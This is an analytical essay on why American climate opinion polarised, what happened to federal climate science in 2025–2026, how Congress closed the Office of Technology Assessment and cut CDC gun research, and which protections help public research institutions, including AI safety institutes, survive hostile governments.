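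By spring 2026 the national averages were close to their highs, with 44% of adults telling Gallup they worried a great deal about climate change. But only 6% of Republicans did, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. Gallup suggests that Trump's reversal of climate policy may have kept general concern high, which would be a thermostatic response. If so, the response came almost entirely from outside his party. In a Pew poll that March, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans favoured more federal action. The gap has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years Pew has asked the question, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

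The share of Americans who blame human activity for global warming depends heavily on how the question is asked, though the party gap is wide in every version. In spring 2026, the share was 64% in Gallup's poll, 59% in the Yale survey and only 48% in Pew's. Pew let people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming; 12% chose that answer and another 17% were not sure, according to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026).

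### Leaders, recession or backlash?

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012) tried to explain the swings in public concern during the 2000s. They used Stimson's method to combine 74 surveys into a quarterly measure of concern from 2002 to 2010, then tested whether it followed extreme weather, access to scientific information, media coverage, signals from politicians or the work of advocacy groups, while allowing for economic conditions.

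Weather had no effect on public concern about climate change, and publishing more science had very little. Cues from politicians and the state of the economy mattered most. Statements by Democrats in Congress raised concern, and Republican votes against environmental bills lowered it. Media coverage mattered too, but it largely followed politicians' actions and the state of the economy.

Nine years of data contain only 36 quarters, a small sample for separating so many causes. The recession also began just before Obama's election, so their effects are hard to tell apart. Gallup found that supporters of both parties became less convinced in the year to March 2009, which fits the recession explanation, since a purely partisan cause should have moved them in opposite directions. Hard times could make people pay less attention to a distant problem, but it is less clear why losing a job would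 make someone doubt the temperature record.

McCright and Dunlap looked at individual answers in ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010. Among Democrats and liberals, people with more education were more likely to accept the science and worry about climate change. Among Republicans and conservatives, education had a weaker effect or the opposite one. The pattern was the same for how well people felt they understood the subject. The gap was wider among more educated people, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. McCright and Dunlap's explanation is that educated people follow politics more closely, so they hear more from the leaders they trust.

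Because the polls questioned different people each year, some of the long-term split between the parties may have come from people leaving a party rather than changing their minds about the climate. Suppose 50 of 100 Republicans accept the science, and 20 of those 50 leave the party because they dislike its direction. The share of Republicans who accept it falls from 50% to 37.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Such departures can't account for 2008–2010, when belief fell among the public as a whole.

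Conservatives also tend to oppose regulation and international treaties on principle. Limiting emissions requires both, and people who dislike a solution may demand more proof of the problem. But conservative values had not changed much since 1997, when the parties were nearly level on climate change. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but did not predict their doubts about evolution. Politicians argue about climate far more than about evolution, so this is good evidence that the political argument spread the doubt.

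Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, think Democrats contributed at least as much to the split as Republican leaders and the industry's campaign, which usually get the blame. They built a measure of climate scepticism from nearly 200 polls, going back to 1986, and used software to track which politicians appeared in news coverage of the subject. Scepticism followed cues from party leaders, especially Democratic ones, even among Republican voters. Republicans apparently took a climate warning from a Democrat they disliked as a reason to doubt it. An essay from The Breakthrough Institute, which often criticises mainstream environmentalists, similarly argues that conservatives heard far more appeals for climate action from their political opponents than they heard denial.

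This can be consistent with Brulle and colleagues' finding that Democratic statements raised concern. Suppose each party has 40% of the public, and a Democratic leader's speech raises concern by ten points among Democrats, lowers it by five among Republicans, and doesn't change it among everyone else. Average concern goes up by two points, and the gap between the parties grows by 15. The speech helps an advocate who needs only a bare majority, but it may hurt one whose bill needs votes from both parties, as climate bills usually do in the Senate.

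Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, which opened in May 2006, does not seem to have driven Republicans away from climate science by itself. Gore was a former Democratic presidential candidate and became the best-known voice on the subject. But the share of Republicans who blamed human activity for warming had already fallen from 52% in 2003 to 44% in March 2006, and it was 46% in March 2007. Years of hearing about the issue mainly from Democrats may have driven Republicans away.

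In Merkley and Stecula's news data, party cues and scepticism moved together, but this doesn't prove that one caused the other. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that congressional attention to climate responded to news and outside events, which could also have affected voters directly. To test for causation, Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants were not a random sample, and reading one message is very different from following the news for years.

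The industry's campaign and the Democratic cues may also have depended on each other for their effect. A warning from Gore is more likely to repel a Republican who has already heard from a think tank that the science is a pretext for regulation. If Democrats had stayed silent, they would have avoided the backlash, but few politicians would have proposed climate laws.

### What the IPCC kept intact

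The scientific case grew stronger throughout these swings. Two United Nations agencies had set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess it. Governments and scientific organisations nominate experts, who work unpaid. They review published studies rather than do new research, and respond to thousands of comments. Delegates from member governments then approve the summary line by line, and every delegation has to accept it. This makes the reports slow and cautious, but also hard for a government to disown. George W. Bush's delegates approved the 2007 summary, which called warming "unequivocal".

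The table sets the panel's wording on the human role beside the share of each party that blamed human activity in Gallup's polls.

| IPCC report | Human influence as the main cause of recent warming | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | "Likely" (at least a two-thirds chance) | 53% in 2001 | 70% in 2001 |
| 2007 | "Very likely" (over 90%) | 46% in 2007 | 75% in 2007 |
| 2013 | "Extremely likely" (over 95%) | 35% in 2013 | 77% in 2013 |
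| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet | 28% in 2026 | 90% in 2026 |

New evidence can't explain why Republicans became less convinced while the experts became more certain. The experts probably weren't following politics either, since they came from dozens of countries with different kinds of government.

Sceptics have a fairer complaint about how scientists behaved. In one of the stolen emails, the head of the East Anglia unit promised to keep two papers he thought worthless out of the next IPCC report, though the report ended up citing both. Several inquiries criticised the unit for withholding data but found no fraud. In January 2010 the IPCC also had to withdraw a claim in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. It tightened its procedures after a review by the world's science academies. Neither episode changed the main findings, because many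 research groups had reached them separately.

Studies find that between 90% and 100% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. In the Yale survey, though, only 54% of Americans knew that most scientists think warming is happening, and a quarter thought there was a lot of disagreement among scientists. The panel and the journals protected the scientific consensus but had no way to get it to the public through people the public trusted.

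### The measures of 2025 and 2026

American climate policy changed with each president. Obama's administration issued limits on power plant emissions in 2015, Trump's replaced them in 2019, and Biden's wrote new ones in 2024. American climate research mostly continued during Trump's first term. In November 2018, his administration published the fourth National Climate Assessment, a report required by a 1990 law. Trump said he didn't believe its economic findings.

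In April 2025, Trump's second administration dismissed nearly 400 volunteers who were writing the next National Climate Assessment, and that summer it took down the website that held the earlier ones. The law still required a report, but it did not require the government to keep particular authors. Two American scientific societies offered to publish the volunteers' work in their journals, which would preserve the research but not give it the standing of an official report.

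The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs much of the country's climate monitoring, lost hundreds of staff in early 2025. The White House then asked Congress to close NOAA's research office and cut NASA's science budget by nearly half. The Republican-controlled Congress rejected most of these cuts in January 2026. Weather forecasts and research jobs have supporters in every state, including people who don't care about the climate.

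Trump left the Paris climate agreement on his first day back in office. In January 2026 he withdrew from 66 other international organisations and treaties, including the climate convention that Bush had signed in 1992, The Spokesman-Review reports. He also withdrew from the IPCC. The panel can manage without American delegates, since scientific organisations can still nominate American authors and other governments can replace American funding. But it can't replace data from American satellites and ocean buoys, because it only assesses measurements that others make.

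The most consequential measure was the repeal of the 2009 "endangerment finding", in which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The finding meant that the Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit these gases from new vehicles. In 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind it, citing a report by five researchers whom the energy secretary had picked for their doubts about mainstream climate science. That September the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the evidence for the finding was stronger than in 2009. When the EPA rescinded the finding in February 2026, it argued mainly that the law gave it no authority to regulate these gases. Scientists had made the attack on the evidence hard to defend, but the government was able to repeal the finding without relying on that attack.

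The EPA then repealed most of Biden's carbon limits on power plants in September 2026, effective that November, citing cost and technical feasibility. According to the National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026), the agency also proposed removing the remaining limits, using reasoning from the February decision.

Opponents of the February repeal went to court within days. Lotshaw (2026) reports in *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* that on 5 October a federal appeals panel refused to suspend the repeal while one of the challenges, from a group of young people, goes ahead. Menton (2026), who supports the repeal, complains in the blog post *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* that the court is moving slowly. He suspects the case will still be open in 2029, when a Democratic president could restore the finding.

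## Which public institutions survive a hostile change of government

In January 2026 Congress protected most of the federal climate research budget from cuts sought by the president. Thirty years earlier, Congress was making cuts itself. Republicans won both chambers in November 1994, for the first time in four decades. Within two years they had closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, and removed federal funding for gun injury research. Gun research got dedicated funding again in the 2020 budget, but the OTA never reopened.

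### An office that avoided taking sides

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because it no longer wanted to depend on the president's experts. By law, the office was to give Congress "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* reports that the OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and that it produced about 750 publications. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on the board that approved its projects.

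Some of the reports had a clear effect. *Science and Congress* (Keiper 2005) describes a 1983 report that found no scientific basis for screening employees with lie detectors. Congress restricted the practice in 1988, largely because of that report. Another report, on new computers for the Social Security Administration, helped Congress save several hundred million dollars.

In the office's early years, board members placed their own aides on its staff, and in 1977 critics in both parties accused Senator Edward Kennedy, the board's chairman, of using it for his own purposes. The next director took control of hiring, and his successor, John Gibbons, kept the office out of political fights from 1979. Its reports set out the advantages and drawbacks of several options and left the choice to Congress.

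Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* that an institution's structure shapes its experts' strategy. A president's adviser has one boss and can share that boss's aims. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for committee chairs from both parties and both chambers, any of whom might control its budget after the next election, so taking sides would have been dangerous. Staying neutral won it respect, and a 1991 project by two Washington think tanks, quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), found that members of both parties considered the office highly credible.

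But a list of options helps both sides of an argument, so neither side owes its victory to the people who wrote it. Bimber says the office "did not swing votes or change public opinion in a visible way". Most members also never dealt with it, because requests came from committee chairs. The many new Republicans elected in 1994 hardly knew it existed. The historian Gregory Kunkle warned in 1995 that by dodging controversy the office risked "becoming invisible".

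The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) made enemies despite its neutrality. In 1984 a physicist working for the OTA concluded that Reagan's proposed missile defence had almost no chance of working as advertised. A 900-page report in 1988 estimated that the system might stop "a modest fraction" of Soviet missiles. Senator Jesse Helms called the office's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted", and many Republicans were still angry about it in 1995.

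Cato Unbound suggests that a less neutral office might have survived with the support of one party. This seems doubtful, because that party would probably have been the Democrats, who had just lost both chambers of Congress.

### How Congress closed it

The new Republican leaders had promised to cut spending, starting with Congress. The OTA cost about 1% of Congress's budget, so closing it would save little, but abolishing a whole agency would show that they were serious. They also complained that its reports took up to two years and that other offices could do the same work. According to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, critics had raised very similar objections around 1970, before the office existed, so its record can't have been the only reason for the complaints.

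Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman from New York, proposed to keep a smaller OTA, with a budget of $15 million, inside the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' questions. *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (American Institute of Physics, 1995) reports that in June the House accepted Houghton's wording by 228 to 201, then rejected the funding by a single vote. Democrats protested that the leadership had ignored two members who were still trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the House then approved the money by 220 to 204.

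In July the Senate rejected a similar attempt to save OTA, 54 to 45 (AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995)). Two senior Republicans, Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, had co-sponsored it. Hatch's support was surprising, since his attacks had helped drive out an earlier director in 1979.

Negotiators from the two chambers then agreed to close the office. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995) reports that the House had taken the $15 million from the Library of Congress. The negotiators returned that money to the library, according to the Congressional Record. They also provided $3.6 million for an orderly shutdown. The OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

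The same bill gave the Congressional Budget Office, another of Congress's advisory agencies, an extra $1.1 million to estimate what federal laws would cost the states, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. Members who wanted to cut spending needed such estimates, but they could pass any bill without hearing from the OTA. Bimber writes that the OTA's role in making policy was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of Congress's other agencies.

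About fifty of the OTA's staff eventually went to the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Its last director, Roger Herdman, doubted that Congress could get the same service from anyone else (Sternberg 1995, *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*). The GAO, Congress's audit agency, became a partial substitute. It began with a $500,000 trial and produced 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 it opened a dedicated office with 49 analysts and plans for 140. The House rejected an attempt to revive the OTA in 2018 by 217 to 195 (FedScoop, *Attempt to reinstate the congressional technology office falls flat in House*).

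### The money for gun research

In the early 1990s the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, began to study gun injuries much as it studied other causes of death, to help health officials prevent them. Mark Rosenberg, who led the research, told ABC News that its first study found that keeping a gun at home did not necessarily make people safer. He said these results "weren't pleasing to the NRA", the National Rifle Association, which then stepped up its attacks on the programme. The NRA did not respond to ABC's request for comment.

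In 1996 Jay Dickey, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, sponsored an amendment that barred the CDC from using federal money to "advocate or promote gun control". Congress also moved $2.6 million, the amount the CDC had been spending on gun research, to subjects such as brain injury. The Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* notes that Congress has renewed the wording every year and since 2011 has applied it to the whole health department.

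The amendment forbids advocacy, not research. TheBlaze's *Congress spending deal includes millions for the feds to research gun violence* quotes the gun industry's trade association, which says the CDC was never barred from such work and lists CDC studies of suicide, lead exposure at shooting ranges and violence in Wilmington, Delaware. But an official deciding whether to fund a study of guns in the home could not know whether Congress would treat an unwelcome result as advocacy. Congress had just shown what it could do to the budget, and turning the study down carried no risk.

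A gun researcher writing for the scientific publisher BioMed Central says that in the 15 years after the amendment, funding for preventing gun injuries fell by 96% and academic publishing on gun violence fell by over 60%. A 96% cut from $2.6 million would leave about $100,000 a year. Publishing fell much less than funding, so universities and private donors probably kept some of the work going.

The amendment may not have caused the whole decline. Gun killings in America fell sharply during the 1990s, which might have reduced interest in the subject anyway. Comparing gun violence with other causes of death avoids part of this problem. KFF Health News' *Congress To Fund Gun Violence Research For The First Time Since 1990s* cites a 2017 analysis in which gun violence killed about as many people as sepsis but received less than 1% as much research funding. Still, $2.6 million was already very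 little for a problem that killed tens of thousands a year, so some of the gap must predate the amendment.

Congress restored the funding through a compromise. In March 2018, after several mass shootings and large student protests, a statement accompanying a spending bill confirmed that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. The amendment stayed in force, so its supporters did not have to give anything up. Democrats won the House that November and asked for $50 million, and the Republican Senate agreed to half (WABE's *After Two Decades, Congress To Resume Gun Violence Research Funding*). The CDC and the National Institutes of Health received $12.5 million each, with instructions to also study underlying causes and crime prevention.

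Gun research was easier to revive than the OTA for two reasons. The CDC still existed, and adding a line to an agency's budget is much easier than opening a new agency. The public was also reminded after each mass shooting how little anyone knew about preventing them, while few people outside Washington noticed that the OTA had closed.

### How often governments close agencies

The political scientist Herbert Kaufman made the best-known case that agencies hardly ever die. His *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 American agencies that existed in 1923 (85%) still existed in 1973. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) found nearly the opposite. Of 426 agencies that the government created from 1946 onwards, 251 no longer existed by the end of 1997. Lewis gives this share as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic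 Deaths*.

Most of the difference comes from how the two men chose their agencies. If a government opened 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1970, someone who tracked only the agencies on a 1923 list would miss all 60 closures. Kaufman's agencies had also already survived long enough to be on that list, and all of them belonged to cabinet departments, which may give agencies more protection.

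Lewis also defines termination broadly. He counts an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all change, even when its staff continue some of their old work elsewhere. A change of name alone doesn't count. By this standard, the American AI safety institute survived when it became CAISI, because it stayed in the same place. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency counts as terminated, because its functions moved to the State Department in 1999.

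Lewis then estimated how politics and legal status affect an agency's risk of closing in a given year. In simplified form:

annual risk = baseline × e^(0.52U + 0.67G − 0.73S)

U is 1 if the president's party differs from that of the president in office when the agency began, G is 1 if one party holds both the presidency and Congress, and S is 1 if Congress created the agency by law. Otherwise, each is 0. The table uses an invented baseline of 2%.

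| Situation | Agency created by the executive | Agency created by law |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly president, divided government | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Unfriendly president, divided government | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Unfriendly president whose party also holds Congress | 6.6% | 3.2% |

Over a four-year term, the risks in the bottom row add up to about a 24% chance of closure for the first agency and 12% for the second. A complete change, from one party holding everything to the other party holding it all, is worse still, more than tripling the annual risk in a fuller version of the model. A new majority in the House had little effect unless the presidency changed hands too. A separate line in the budget, Lewis's measure of size, did not clearly protect an agency either.

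The figures for legal status may overstate how much a law protects an agency. Congress tends to pass laws for agencies that already have many supporters, and those supporters might have protected them without a law.

Agencies insulated from presidential control also last longer than others, according to Lewis's *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, which takes up a question he left open in 2002. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows the limit of this protection. It belonged to Congress, so no president could interfere with it, but a Democratic president also had little standing to defend it. Before the final vote, the American Institute of Physics predicted that Bill Clinton would not confront Congress over how it ran its own business.

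Age protects an agency less than people used to think. Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), reason that politicians need time to learn about an agency before they decide to end it, so its risk of closure should start low and rise before it falls. American data from 1946 to 1997 fit this pattern better than the traditional view that the risk falls steadily with age. The paper also finds that agencies are safer when the deficit is high, perhaps because closing one costs money at first. The OTA was 23 years old when it closed, and its opponents cited the deficit as a reason to close it.

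Even the Congress of 1995 closed only a minority of its targets. The Heritage Foundation, which supported the cuts, tracked 36 independent agencies that relied on annual funding and that it had recommended closing. Congress ended 13 of them, cut the budgets of another 12 by at least a tenth, and did little or nothing to the remaining 11.

### Five protections and where they failed

| Protection | Where it helped | Where it failed |
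|---|---|---|
| A mandate in law | Lewis's sample of agencies | The OTA |
| Users who need the work | The Congressional Budget Office in 1995 | The OTA |
| Support in both parties | American climate research in 2026 | The attempts to rescue the OTA |
| Several independent funders | The IPCC after the United States left | Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Posts in universities | Keynesian economists after 1980 | American gun researchers |

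The law that created the OTA is still in force. American agencies need one law that authorises them and another each year that funds them, so Congress could close the office by leaving it out of the annual bill. In 2019 the House voted to give it $6 million, which would have reopened it without new authorisation, but the final budget left the money out. A statute therefore protects an agency much better against a president than against Congress. A statute for CAISI would make it harder for the White House to abolish, but CAISI would still need money from Congress every year.

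The OTA also had users, and its advice on the Social Security computers alone saved more than the office cost to run for ten years. But the savings went to taxpayers, most of whom had never heard of the office, and none of its users had to stop work when it closed. An agency is safer if its users would quickly notice if it closed, as developers might if Britain's AI Security Institute stopped finding flaws in their models. Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Smart on Tech* (2023) also predicts that the GAO's new technology office will grow only if committees come to rely on it.

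Support from both parties failed to save the office in 1995 because it came from individual members rather than from the Republican leadership. Houghton could win a vote on the House floor, but nearly all the Republicans in the final negotiations opposed him. After that, members could only accept or reject the whole spending bill, and few would vote down Congress's budget to keep one small office.

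Independent funders help only if an institution is free to take their money, and the Future of Humanity Institute was not. Having several donors protects an institution less if they share advisers and friends, because one scandal or change of opinion can affect them all.

University posts protect the people who already have them. A professor with a permanent job could keep studying guns without federal grants, but a student who chose the subject might never find work. *Experts welcome new federal funding for gun research* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2020) quotes a researcher who had gone 25 years without telling a doctoral student to become a gun researcher. Congress can restore a budget in one vote, but training new researchers takes much longer. Keynesians did not have this problem, because universities kept hiring economists whichever party was in power.

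### Protection for bad ideas

None of these protections requires the work to be right. In the Soviet Union, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and claimed that farmers could change their crops' heredity by changing the conditions they grew in. He promised to improve harvests quickly, and Stalin backed him. Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, opposed Lysenko and died in prison in 1943. In 1948 the Soviet agricultural academy made Lysenko's doctrine official, and many geneticists lost their jobs. Lysenko had institutes, state money, official standing and farms that had to use his methods, and he kept most of his power until 1964.

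A critic of AI safety could fairly worry about a milder version of this. People whose salaries depend on a danger have a reason to keep finding it, and a permanent institute would give them the means. Staff at any research body with a fixed mission have a similar incentive, including at one meant to promote AI.

Having several independent funders and users who are free to choose would not have protected Lysenko. He depended on one government, which silenced his rivals and left farms no choice. If there had been several funders, some would probably have paid for the geneticists' experiments, and farms that were free to choose would have abandoned methods that didn't work. This is a reason to prefer these two protections to a legal mandate, which can entrench a mistake as easily as a good idea.

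But independent money and free choice don't guarantee that a service works either. Homeopaths have paying customers in many countries, although good trials have not shown that their remedies work better than a placebo. Patients often recover anyway and credit the remedy. Similarly, when a government acts to prevent a disaster and none occurs, it can't easily tell whether the danger was ever real.

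The better safeguard is to protect researchers' freedom to reach unwelcome conclusions and to fund rivals to check their findings. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did some of this by including people from opposing sides on its reports' advisory panels. An AI safety institute could do it by stating in advance which test results would lower its estimate of a danger, and by publishing any such results it got. Its funders would also have to promise not to cut its budget for reporting good news.
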